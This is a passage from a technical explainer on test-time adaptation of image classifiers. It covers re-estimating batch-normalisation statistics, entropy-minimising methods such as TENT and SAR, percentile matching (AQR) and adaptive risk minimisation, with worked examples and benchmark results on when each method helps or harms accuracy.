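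Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides all the class scores by one number chosen on labelled validation data. It helped less on corrupted images than recomputing the statistics did. Averaging the predictions of ten networks, each with recomputed statistics, worked best, and on CIFAR-10-C its calibration hardly worsened as the corruptions became more severe. Nado and colleagues also tried recomputing the statistics on non-image data, using records for predicting clicks on advertisements. This slowed the decline in performance as they corrupted the records more heavily.

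### Storing one batch's statistics

Recomputing the statistics for every batch makes the prediction for an image depend on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy avoided this dependence by freezing the statistics after training.

Nado and colleagues therefore computed the statistics on the first batch of 500 images from each corruption and severity, stored them, and used them for all later batches of the same kind. Performance was only marginally worse than when they recomputed the statistics for every batch. Evidently the mean and variance only have to be typical of the corruption and don't have to come from the images being classified. A developer can therefore collect one batch when conditions change, store its statistics, and go back to predicting one image at a time.

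The stored values are useful only while the conditions last. For conditions that drift slowly, Schneider and colleagues suggest a running average that gives older images progressively less weight. They found that it nearly matched the result of full adaptation, even when images arrived one at a time.

### Why it works on corruptions

The sensor example explains how new statistics undo a shift and a change of scale, but not why noise or blur should affect a deep network in that way. Burns and Steinhardt offer an explanation based on the pattern each channel responds to, such as a colour or an edge. Suppose green is a sign of a frog in the training data, and then every picture becomes greener. A picture must now be unusually green, not just moderately green, to be evidence of a frog. Subtracting the new mean from the channel's values makes this adjustment.

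Re-estimating the variance corrects for changes in the spread of activations. For example, blurred edges produce weaker responses in a channel that detects edges, so its activations cluster near zero. Dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining differences.

Colours, edges and fine patterns belong to an image's texture and style rather than its shape. Earlier work had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, and that matching batch-normalisation statistics between two pictures can transfer the style of one to the other. Burns and Steinhardt conclude that BN adaptation works similarly on a whole dataset, mapping the style of the new images back to that of the training images.

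Benz and colleagues tested this reading more directly by comparing the statistics of different batches in a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Two clean batches with different pictures had very similar means and variances, and so did two batches with Gaussian noise. The difference between a clean and a noisy batch was larger, even when both contained the same pictures. So the statistics depended more on the noise than on the objects shown, at least for this layer and this corruption.

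If the account is right, the method should help most when the style changes but the objects do not. Burns and Steinhardt compared ImageNet-C with Stylized ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but have different textures and styles. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-C (a relative gain of 23%) and from 7.1% to 10.2% on Stylized ImageNet (a relative gain of 43%). Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNetV2, a new collection of ordinary photographs without a marked change of style.

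The relative gain in accuracy reached 43% largely because the starting accuracy was low. Accuracy on Stylized ImageNet rose by 3.1 points, about a third of the gain on ImageNet-C, and the network still misclassified nine images in ten. This fits the condition on $a$ and $b$ better than the idea that re-estimating the statistics completely reverses the change in style. One mean and one variance per channel can undo a change that all the images share, but the style in Stylized ImageNet varies from image to image.

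Schneider and colleagues found a similarly modest gain on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, drawings and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50's error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%.

#### How much of the damage the statistics explain

For a single channel, one way to measure the shift is the squared distance between the old and new statistics, relative to the old variance:

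$$\tilde{W}^2 = \frac{(\mu_t - \mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2}.$$

In the sensor example this distance is 0.60, mostly because the mean changed. Schneider and colleagues computed such distances for a ResNet-50 under every corruption and severity, and averaged them over the layers. Error tended to rise with distance. For a single type of corruption, a straight line fitted across severities predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points on average. The same line was off by 5 to 15 points for other corruptions in the same category, such as other kinds of blur, so the distance is only a rough guide to accuracy on a corruption without labels.

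The gains do not support their interpretation that differences in means and variances can account for most of the loss of accuracy on corrupted images. If the statistics were most of the problem, replacing them should recover more than a third of the loss on ImageNet-C. The distance also predicts the errors that remain after adaptation, as one would expect if heavy corruption both shifts the activations and destroys information. The gains do establish that many of the features the network relies on survive in the corrupted images, since changing the statistics could not restore features that the corruption had destroyed.

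The method matches each channel's mean and variance, but not the correlations between channels. Nado and colleagues also found that in the last hidden layer these correlations moved closer to their training values without reaching them. Li and colleagues had considered correcting the correlations too, but decided against it because a batch usually has fewer images than a layer has channels, too few to estimate all the correlations reliably.

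The correction also has to begin early in the network. When Nado and colleagues replaced the statistics in only the last batch-normalisation layer, the network did worse than with no adaptation. A new mean and variance at the end cannot correct the errors built up in earlier layers.

### Gains by corruption and severity

Most of these experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and report averages over all the corruptions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) break the average down for CIFAR-10-C in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They recomputed a pre-trained Wide ResNet's statistics for each batch of 200 images, in all 75 combinations of 15 corruptions and 5 severities. Accuracy rose by 12.17 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.40 to 15.10.

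| Severity | Stored statistics | New statistics | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 11.6 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 15.7 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 23.1 |

The improvement depends as much on the type of corruption as on its severity. Re-estimating the statistics raised accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on noise, 14.4 on blur, 7.3 on digital artefacts and 4.6 on weather. The hardest case was impulse noise at the highest severity, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%. Weather effects left less room for improvement because the network already handled them fairly well with its stored statistics.

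The size of the gain also depends on the individual network. Benz and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet of the same design on CIFAR-10-C, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points, from 78.4% to 86.8%. The two networks are about a point apart after adaptation, so most of the difference in their gains comes from the network in the 2026 study starting five points lower.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size on six of the corruptions. Accuracy was 68.5% with the stored statistics, 82.3% with batches of 32, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. As on ImageNet-C, a few dozen images gave most of the improvement.

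They compared the method with TENT, which recomputes the statistics in the same way but also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network's predictions more confident. TENT gained 13.29 points, so recomputing the statistics alone accounted for more than 90% of that gain. Adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ helped most where the network performed worst, adding 3.2 points on severe impulse noise. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap widely, and the comparison covers only one network and one benchmark.

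Re-estimating the statistics lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 combinations. All seven were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the network was already at least 90% accurate. For example, accuracy fell by 0.79 points on the mildest change in brightness.

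## When re-estimated statistics lower accuracy

Guha Majumdar and Saha found only small drops in accuracy on mild corruptions. BN adaptation can lower accuracy far more when a channel's mean and variance change for a reason other than a shift and rescaling shared by all the images.

Take the channel from the sensor example again, with class means of −1 and +1, standard deviations of 0.5 and a threshold at 0. This time the sensor stays the same, but 90% of the new images come from the upper class, up from half in training. The channel's new statistics are

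$$\mu_t = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.25 + (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.61.$$

The new sensor also gave a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.61. BN adaptation uses only these two numbers, so it makes the same correction in both cases. With the new sensor, the correction raised accuracy from about 69% to 97.7%. Here it moves the threshold from 0 to 0.8. Only 66% of the upper class lies above 0.8, so accuracy falls from 97.7% to about 69%.

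The size of the loss depends on how unequal the classes are:

| Share of new images from the upper class | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, new statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60% | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| 70% | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 97.7% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 97.7% | 69.0% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 50.0% |

A moderate class imbalance lowers accuracy only slightly, but accuracy falls quickly as the imbalance grows. If all the new images belong to one class, the threshold sits at that class's mean and the classifier gets half of them wrong.

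### Label shift and network depth

Burns and Steinhardt tested label shift on CIFAR-10-C by keeping only some of the ten classes, while the network could still predict any of the ten labels. Re-estimation raised accuracy by 11 points when all the classes were present, but the adapted network's accuracy fell as they removed classes, dropping below 50% when only one was left.

Most of the harm came from the deeper layers. Burns and Steinhardt's network had 37 batch-normalisation layers. When they kept the stored statistics in the last 16 and re-estimated the rest, accuracy stayed high even when the batch contained a single class. Keeping the stored statistics in the first 16 did not help. Their explanation is that early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, while later layers respond to patterns that belong to particular classes, so the mean of a late channel depends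 heavily on which classes are in the batch. They found the same pattern on TinyImageNet-C, a corrupted dataset with more classes, but the difference between early and late layers was smaller.

A developer who expects unequal classes can therefore update only the earlier layers.

### Image regions that change differently

If only part of each picture changes, re-estimating a channel's single mean and variance also alters the part that did not.

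Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this with a channel that has two positions. Activations at the first position have a mean of 2 for one class and 6 for the other, while those at the second have a mean of 4 for both classes. All the standard deviations are 1. A classifier that checks whether the first activation exceeds 4 is right 97.7% of the time.

Now suppose the second activation is always 0. The classifier ignores that position, so with the stored statistics it works as well as before. But the channel's overall mean has dropped from 4 to 2, and re-estimation maps the new mean back to 4. The lower class has a mean of exactly 2, so it straddles the threshold after re-estimation. The classifier gets half of that class wrong, and its overall accuracy falls to about 75%.

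In a test on real images, Burns and Steinhardt replaced the outer part of every picture with a black border, leaving the central quarter of its area visible. The network had never trained on such borders, so its accuracy was already low with the stored statistics. Re-estimation lowered it further, from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. In the channels they inspected, the border had changed the mean, and the correction then put the activations in the centre of the picture on the wrong scale.

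### Examples that change differently

The mean and variance can also change when one kind of image within a class becomes more common. Suppose that half of a class has activations around −9 and half around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classifier assigns negative values to this class. The classifier then misclassifies about 8% of the class. If the share around −9 rises to three-quarters, the error with stored statistics falls to 4%, because fewer examples are near the threshold.

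Suppose the layer re-estimates its statistics on this class alone. The mean has moved from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13, so an activation of −1 becomes

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{17}{13}}\,(-1+7) - 5 \approx 1.9.$$

That is on the wrong side of the threshold, and the error rises to about 24%. Neither the class proportions nor the individual images have changed.

Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics can lower accuracy even on ordinary test sets. During training on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Burns and Steinhardt padded the images with blank pixels and cropped them at random, so many training images, but no test images, had a blank strip at the edge. The strips produced a spike of similar activations in a first-layer channel, and the channel's mean was lower on test images because they lacked this spike. Re-estimation compensated for the lower mean by raising all the test images' activations,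 even though the network could already classify images without strips.

Estimating the new statistics on images cropped and flipped as in training removes this mismatch. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Stored statistics | New statistics | New statistics from cropped and flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
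| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

The first three rows contain ordinary test images with no deliberate shift, so they show how much accuracy adapting loses when there is nothing to correct. Cropping and flipping prevents nearly all of that loss, but it also reduces the gain on ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet. Whether to crop and flip therefore depends on the shift, which the developer may not know.

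Both of these failures can occur under covariate shift, even without label shift, because the shift breaks the condition that every image and position changes in the same way. Burns and Steinhardt warn that this condition may be hard to check in practice, and doubt that the method is reliable enough for high-stakes uses where the shift is unforeseen.

### Mixed corruptions and natural photographs

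Schneider and colleagues estimated statistics for each corruption separately, and also with all the corruptions and severities shuffled together. In the shuffled setting, the ResNet-50's error was 61.1% with the stored statistics and 60.9% with re-estimated ones, so almost all the benefit disappeared.

In the sensor example, suppose half the images come from a sensor that changes $x$ to $0.8 + 0.70x$ and half from one that changes it to $-0.8 + 0.70x$. Separate statistics for each sensor would restore accuracy to 97.7%. Together, the images have a mean of 0 and a variance of $0.61 + 0.64 = 1.25$, the same as in training. Re-estimation therefore changes nothing, and accuracy stays at 69%.

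Natural photographs can differ from the training images in many ways at once. ObjectNet, for example, shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks on ObjectNet, the shuffled corruptions and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions).

| Type of network | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
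| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 21.8 | 38.9 | 36.2 |
| Batch normalisation, new statistics | 24.0 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Group normalisation | 29.2 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixup | 28.5 | 43.2 | 35.0 |

Batch normalisation with re-estimation clearly beat group normalisation and Fixup when each corruption had its own statistics, but it did worse than both on ObjectNet and the shuffled corruptions. A developer who expects varied inputs may therefore do better with a network that never uses batch statistics.

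ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Schneider and colleagues found that the error rate on these images stayed above 99% after adaptation. Nado and colleagues used a different network, a DenseNet-121, and its accuracy rose from 1.80% to 1.87%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that networks fail on such images mainly because of the features they have learned, which new means and variances cannot replace.

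On ImageNetV2, which was collected by imitating the original ImageNet process, re-estimating the statistics lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics were still suitable for these images, so replacing them with estimates from small batches mainly added noise. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the drop in accuracy shrank as the batches grew, but even large batches gave no gain.

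#### Accuracy and calibration on mixed corruptions

Nado and colleagues also mixed up to 19 types of corruption in batches of 500 and found that re-estimated statistics still beat the stored ones. This seems to contradict Schneider and colleagues' null result, but Schneider and colleagues mainly counted wrong answers, while Nado and colleagues mainly measured calibration. Calibration improves if an overconfident network becomes less confident, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

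On ImageNetV2, re-estimating the statistics lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but improved calibration, reducing expected calibration error from 8.5 to 6.5 points. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and confidence, got slightly worse. For an average of ten networks, which was already well calibrated, re-estimation worsened all three measures.

One possible mechanism is the division by the standard deviation. Nado and colleagues compare this step to temperature scaling, because dividing by a larger number makes the network less confident. Mixing corruptions that have different means increases the variance of the batch, so the network may become less confident without becoming more accurate.

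#### Networks pre-trained on very large datasets

Networks already trained on many kinds of images benefit less from re-estimation and can lose accuracy. For the larger of the two networks pre-trained on Instagram images that Schneider and colleagues tested, re-estimation raised the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 45.7 to 47.3.

Nado and colleagues also found that re-estimating the statistics lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C for Noisy Student, a network trained with 300 million additional images. They suggest that many of these images resembled the corrupted ones, which made the stored statistics more reliable than estimates from one batch.

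### Small and ordered batches

Small batches can have unbalanced classes even when the dataset is balanced. In the two-class example, 29% of random batches of eight images contain at least six from the same class. This accidental label shift adds to the ordinary uncertainty of estimating a mean from few values.

Larger batches do not solve the problem if similar images arrive together. A camera may record the same object for several minutes, and a clinic may see patients with one condition on the same day. If images arrive one class at a time, each batch corresponds to the last row of the label-shift table, where accuracy is 50%, even though the full dataset is balanced. Shuffling solves this for a stored test set, but a system that has to answer immediately cannot wait for images from the other classes.

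Developers can reduce the dependence on the current batch in several ways:

- A running average over many batches, which Schneider and colleagues suggest for drifting conditions, has to cover enough time to include all the classes, but not so much that it mixes old conditions with new ones. If the weather changes faster than the classes do, no averaging period meets both requirements.
- Some newer methods keep a store of recent images and sample it so that the classes are balanced. They have no true labels, so they must rely on the network's own predictions to decide which class an image belongs to.
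- Instance normalisation computes the mean and variance of each channel from one image alone. Other images then have no effect on the prediction, but the layer also removes information about how strongly a pattern occurs in the image as a whole.
- Group normalisation, which also works within one image, preserves some of this information because several channels share their statistics.

Instance normalisation lowers accuracy more on some datasets than on others. In Burns and Steinhardt's tests, networks trained with it reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C, close to the 83.6% of batch normalisation with re-estimated statistics. On clean TinyImageNet images, they reached only 45.3%, compared with 63.8% for ordinary batch normalisation and 59.3% for the best version of group normalisation. The larger drop on TinyImageNet suggests that the information instance normalisation discards matters more when there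 are many classes.

Mixing in the stored statistics also limits the harm from an unrepresentative image or batch, and it needs no retraining.

### TENT: changing the scale and shift as well

Besides re-estimating the statistics, TENT trains each layer's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which make up well under 1% of a ResNet-50's parameters. There are no labels to train on, so TENT minimises the entropy of the network's predictions,

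$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. For two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when the network is certain. For each batch, TENT does the following:

1. Run the images through the network with statistics computed from the batch.
2. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
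3. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by one gradient step that lowers this average.
4. Keep the changed values for the next batch.

The method relies on the observation that confident predictions are usually more accurate, but entropy does not depend on whether a prediction is correct. A network that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. In the two-class example, a large enough $\beta$ would produce this result by putting every activation above the threshold, and accuracy would be 50% on balanced classes.

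Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, observed this collapse in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on images with severe Gaussian noise. As adaptation continued, the network assigned more and more images to one class. The gradients grew sharply, then dropped almost to zero. At that point the entropy is so low that further training changes almost nothing, so the network does not recover. With moderate noise, the same network remained stable.

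#### TENT with different normalisation layers

BN adaptation without training starts afresh with each batch, so a bad batch affects only its own predictions. TENT carries its changes from one batch to the next. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) name two long-term risks in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey of methods for changing conditions. A network can build up errors by training on its own mistaken predictions, and it can lose what it learned from the original training data.

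Niu and colleagues tested three networks under conditions that make these errors more likely: one image at a time, images sorted by class, and 15 corruptions mixed together. One network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. It uses layer normalisation, which standardises the features within each input and so doesn't depend on the batch. For the group- and layer-normalised networks, adaptation trains only the scale and shift. Niu and colleagues also developed SAR and SAR², which add safeguards against collapse. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

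| Network | Method | One image at a time | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | – |
| | TENT | 0.1 | 2.1 | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | TENT | 21.5 | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| | SAR | 34.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| | SAR² | 53.8 | 51.7 | 43.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | No adaptation | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
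| | TENT | 47.7 | 47.3 | 16.5 |
| | SAR | 56.3 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| | SAR² | 67.4 | 64.6 | 61.2 |

When TENT adapts a model with batch normalisation to one image at a time, its accuracy is 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. TENT had worked well on CIFAR-10-C for Guha Majumdar and Saha, but they used batches of 200 images, with only one type of corruption in each batch.

On images sorted by class, TENT raised the vision transformer's average accuracy by 17 points, but this average hides collapses on some types of corruption. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 76.1% on brightness changes but fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise.

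Replacing batch normalisation does not always make TENT more stable. With evenly mixed classes and severe noise, TENT worked well on the batch-normalised ResNet-50 but made the group-normalised one less accurate than it was without adaptation. Re-centring each channel on every batch may counteract a drift towards predicting one class. This would help when the classes are balanced, although the same re-centring lowers accuracy under label shift.

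#### Safeguards against collapse

SAR stands for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation. It trains only on images whose entropy is below $0.4 \ln 1000 \approx 2.8$, because images with high entropy often have large, unreliable gradients. In a run on 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise, this left 12,710 images for training. SAR then minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} H(\theta + \epsilon),$$

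the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters, which favours settings where a single bad update does little harm. If the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low, SAR restores the original parameters.

SAR² also tries to prevent collapse in the features from which the network computes its class scores. It keeps an average feature vector for each predicted class and adds two penalties. The first discourages different features from carrying the same information. The second discourages the network from confidently assigning the mean of these averages to any one class, a kind of bias that Niu and colleagues had seen grow unusually fast before collapse.

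These safeguards help, but their benefit depends on the length of the test. When the group-normalised network was tested on all the corruptions in sequence, with images sorted by class and no resets between corruptions, SAR reached 27.4% accuracy, below the 30.6% without adaptation, while SAR² reached 49.3%. The SAR² results come from its own developers. SAR² also takes about twice as long as TENT (226 seconds versus 110 for 50,000 images).

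### Adaptation without batch normalisation

BN adaptation remains a low-compute option for convolutional networks when many images share the same corruption and the classes are well mixed. But many current models, including most transformers, use layer normalisation, which has no stored mean and variance to replace. Their activations can still shift, as Schneider and colleagues argued for group normalisation, so a developer has to add a separate correction for that shift.

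Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, do this by matching percentiles. Their method, AQR, works with batch, group or layer normalisation and does not train any parameters:

1. After training, run a sample of training images through the network. Mehrbod and colleagues used 10,000.
2. For each channel, store the percentiles $p^S_0, p^S_1, \dots, p^S_{100}$ of the normalisation layer's outputs.
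3. For each new batch, compute the corresponding percentiles $p^T_0, p^T_1, \dots, p^T_{100}$.
4. Map each activation to the same relative position in the training distribution.

For an activation $x$ between $p^T_j$ and $p^T_{j+1}$, the last step is

$$\text{AQR}(x) = p^S_j + \frac{x - p^T_j}{p^T_{j+1} - p^T_j}\,\bigl(p^S_{j+1} - p^S_j\bigr).$$

An activation halfway between the batch's 50th and 51st percentiles therefore moves to the point halfway between the same two percentiles of the training activations. Matching 101 values instead of a mean and a variance can also correct changes in the shape of the distribution. Mehrbod and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and one hidden layer, percentile matching exactly reverses any change that applies the same strictly increasing function to all of a unit's activations. Matching the mean and variance does so only if that function is linear.

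The extremes are hard to estimate because the smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 are much less extreme than those in 10,000 images. The researchers therefore drew 1,000 samples of 100 values from the training data and averaged their minima and maxima. With batches of 128, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.8% to 33.7%. Cutting off the values outside the 1st and 99th percentiles reduced accuracy to 3.4%, so accuracy depends heavily on the few most extreme activations.

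The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 512.

| Network | No adaptation | BN adaptation | AQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 19.4% | 32.9% | 34.2% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 32.6% | – | 37.3% |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 24.6% | – | 28.9% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on a larger dataset | 40.6% | – | 45.9% |

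AQR adds little to BN adaptation where both are possible. Its main advantage is that it also works on networks where BN adaptation isn't possible, where it gained four to five points. But it can also lower accuracy. At medium severity, it raised the group-normalised network's accuracy on fog from 55.8% to 68.7% but lowered it on speckle noise from 57.7% to 50.1%. With mild corruptions and batches of 128, that network's average accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.0%.

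Mehrbod and colleagues also compared AQR with TENT and SAR, and AQR usually did better. However, they reset TENT and SAR after every batch, so each method took only one training step per batch. Resetting prevents long-term collapse but also stops the methods from improving as they see more images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would perform in continuous use.

AQR does not solve label shift. In the example with 90% of images in the upper class, matching the whole distribution forces the classifier to assign half the images to each class, as in training, so its accuracy can be at most 60%, compared with 69% for BN adaptation and 97.7% with no correction. For the ImageNet vision transformers, Mehrbod and colleagues got better results by applying AQR only in the upper half of the network. If transformers behave like the convolutional networks that Burns and Steinhardt tested,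 those are the layers where unequal classes lower accuracy the most.

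## Training a network so that re-estimation helps every group

BN adaptation replaces a trained network's statistics but keeps the weights fitted to the old ones. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) proposed training the weights to handle this change. Under adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), each training batch comes from a single group, so the network learns to work with one group's statistics and can later use those of a group it has never seen. The method requires group labels during training, as group DRO does, and unlabelled inputs at test time, as BN adaptation does.

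*Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a looped character that could be a "2" or an "a". Based on the training data alone, "2" is the better guess. But if the same writer's other 2s have no loops, the character is more likely an "a". A network can use this clue without labels if it sees the writer's characters as one batch.

### The training loop

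ARM-BN is the version for networks with batch normalisation. It repeats five steps:

1. Pick a training group at random, with equal chances for all groups.
2. Draw $K$ labelled examples from that group.
3. Run the inputs through the network, using the mean and variance of these $K$ inputs in every batch-normalisation layer.
4. Compare the predictions with the labels and average the losses.
5. Take a gradient step on the weights, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

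In practice each gradient step covers several groups, with separate statistics for each. In use, the network receives $K$ unlabelled inputs from a new group and performs only step 3. With $S$ training groups, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{z=1}^{S} \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\bigl(x_k, y_k; \theta'\bigr)\right], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \dots, x_K),$$

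where $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over batches from group $z$ and $h$ is the adaptation step, which sees no labels. In ARM-BN, $h$ keeps all the weights and replaces only the statistics. The objective is an average over groups, so unlike group DRO it does not put extra weight on the group with the highest loss.

Ordinary training also normalises each batch with its own statistics, but its batches mix the groups. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 in one group and 4 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A batch with equal numbers from each has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.24. After normalisation, the groups are centred at −0.89 and 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.45 each, and the later layers learn from these values. If BN adaptation then uses a batch from the second group alone, the later layers receive values centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, whereas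 ARM-BN trains them on such values from the start.

### Experiments on new users and corruptions

Zhang and colleagues tested ARM on four image datasets:

- Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits at 14 angles from 0 to 130 degrees, and each angle is a group. The training set has 32,292 images, but only 108 for each of the two rarest angles. The same angles appear in the test.
- FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters, and each writer is a group. The 35 test writers do not appear in training.
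- For CIFAR-10-C and TinyImageNet-C, each group is one corruption at one severity. The networks trained on 56 of these groups and were tested on 22 others, mostly of different types.

Training on corrupted images breaks the usual rule for these benchmarks, so results on the last two datasets are not comparable with those of networks trained only on clean images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. ARM-CML is another version of ARM, in which a small second network summarises the batch and passes the summary to the classifier.

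| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 80.3 / 95.1 | 65.7 / 80.3 | same as ERM | same as ERM |
| Group DRO | 79.9 / 94.9 | 57.5 / 76.5 | 49.3 / 65.7 | 14.2 / 31.6 |
| BN adaptation | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| ARM-BN | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
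| ARM-CML | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |

Group DRO beats ERM only on Rotated MNIST, the one dataset where the test groups also appear in training. On the other three, its worst-group accuracy is lower than ERM's. Minimising the largest loss among known writers or corruptions evidently did not prepare the network for new ones.

#### Adaptation and group-wise batches

BN adaptation is ARM-BN without the group-wise batches, so comparing the two in the table gives a rough estimate of how much of ARM-BN's gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM comes from those batches.

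| Source of the gain | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (ERM to BN adaptation) | 3.5 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Group-wise training (BN adaptation to ARM-BN) | 5.3 | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

On the corrupted images, most of the gain comes from adaptation, which does not need group labels. The 5.3-point gain on Rotated MNIST may overstate the value of group-wise batches, because ARM-BN also draws the rare angles about 21 times as often as ERM does. Equal sampling without adaptation gained 5.8 points there. Separating the two effects would require a network trained on mixed batches with equal sampling and then adapted. The corruption groups are all the same size, so their smaller gains of 1.1 and 1.8 points are better estimates of what group-wise batches contribute.

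On FEMNIST, ARM-BN's worst-group accuracy is too noisy to interpret, with a standard error of 3.2 points over three runs. Its average accuracy is more precise, and group-wise training raised it by 3.2 points.

Group-wise batches matter much more for ARM-CML, which has to learn how to adapt. When Zhang and colleagues trained its summary network on mixed batches, worst-group accuracy on Rotated MNIST was 63.5%, which is 24.5 points lower than with group-wise batches and lower than ERM's. A summary of a mixed batch contains little information about any one angle, so the classifier cannot learn what a summary of a single angle means.

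In earlier versions of the paper, ARM-BN beat BN adaptation in worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.7 on FEMNIST. In the final version, it led by only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and trailed by 1.2 on FEMNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to rewritten code, more tuning of all the methods and differences between computing environments.

#### Results on WILDS

They also tested ARM-BN on datasets from the *WILDS* benchmark. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

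| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | BN adaptation | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumour identification | 70.3 | 68.4 | 88.6 | 87.2 |
| RxRx1, cell images | 29.9 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | 71.6 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| FMoW, satellite images, average | 53.0 | 52.1 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 24.6 |

On Camelyon17, BN adaptation alone provides the whole gain. On iWildCam, it lowers performance by 25 points, and group-wise training recovers nearly all of them. Label shift is a likely reason for the drop, since one camera may photograph mostly one or two species. Group-wise training exposes the network to such imbalances by using batches from single cameras. However, ARM-BN still scores below ERM on macro F1, which counts every species equally (23.2 compared with 31.0).

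Group-wise training fails most clearly on FMoW, where it lowers average accuracy by 9.6 points and worst-region accuracy by 5.6 points relative to BN adaptation. This may be because normalising each group separately discards differences between groups that help to identify the class, but the experiment does not test this.

### What ARM assumes

ARM requires a group label for every training example. These labels often require no extra work, because a dataset may already record who wrote a character or which camera took a photograph. Zhang and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, so they needed group labels for that data too.

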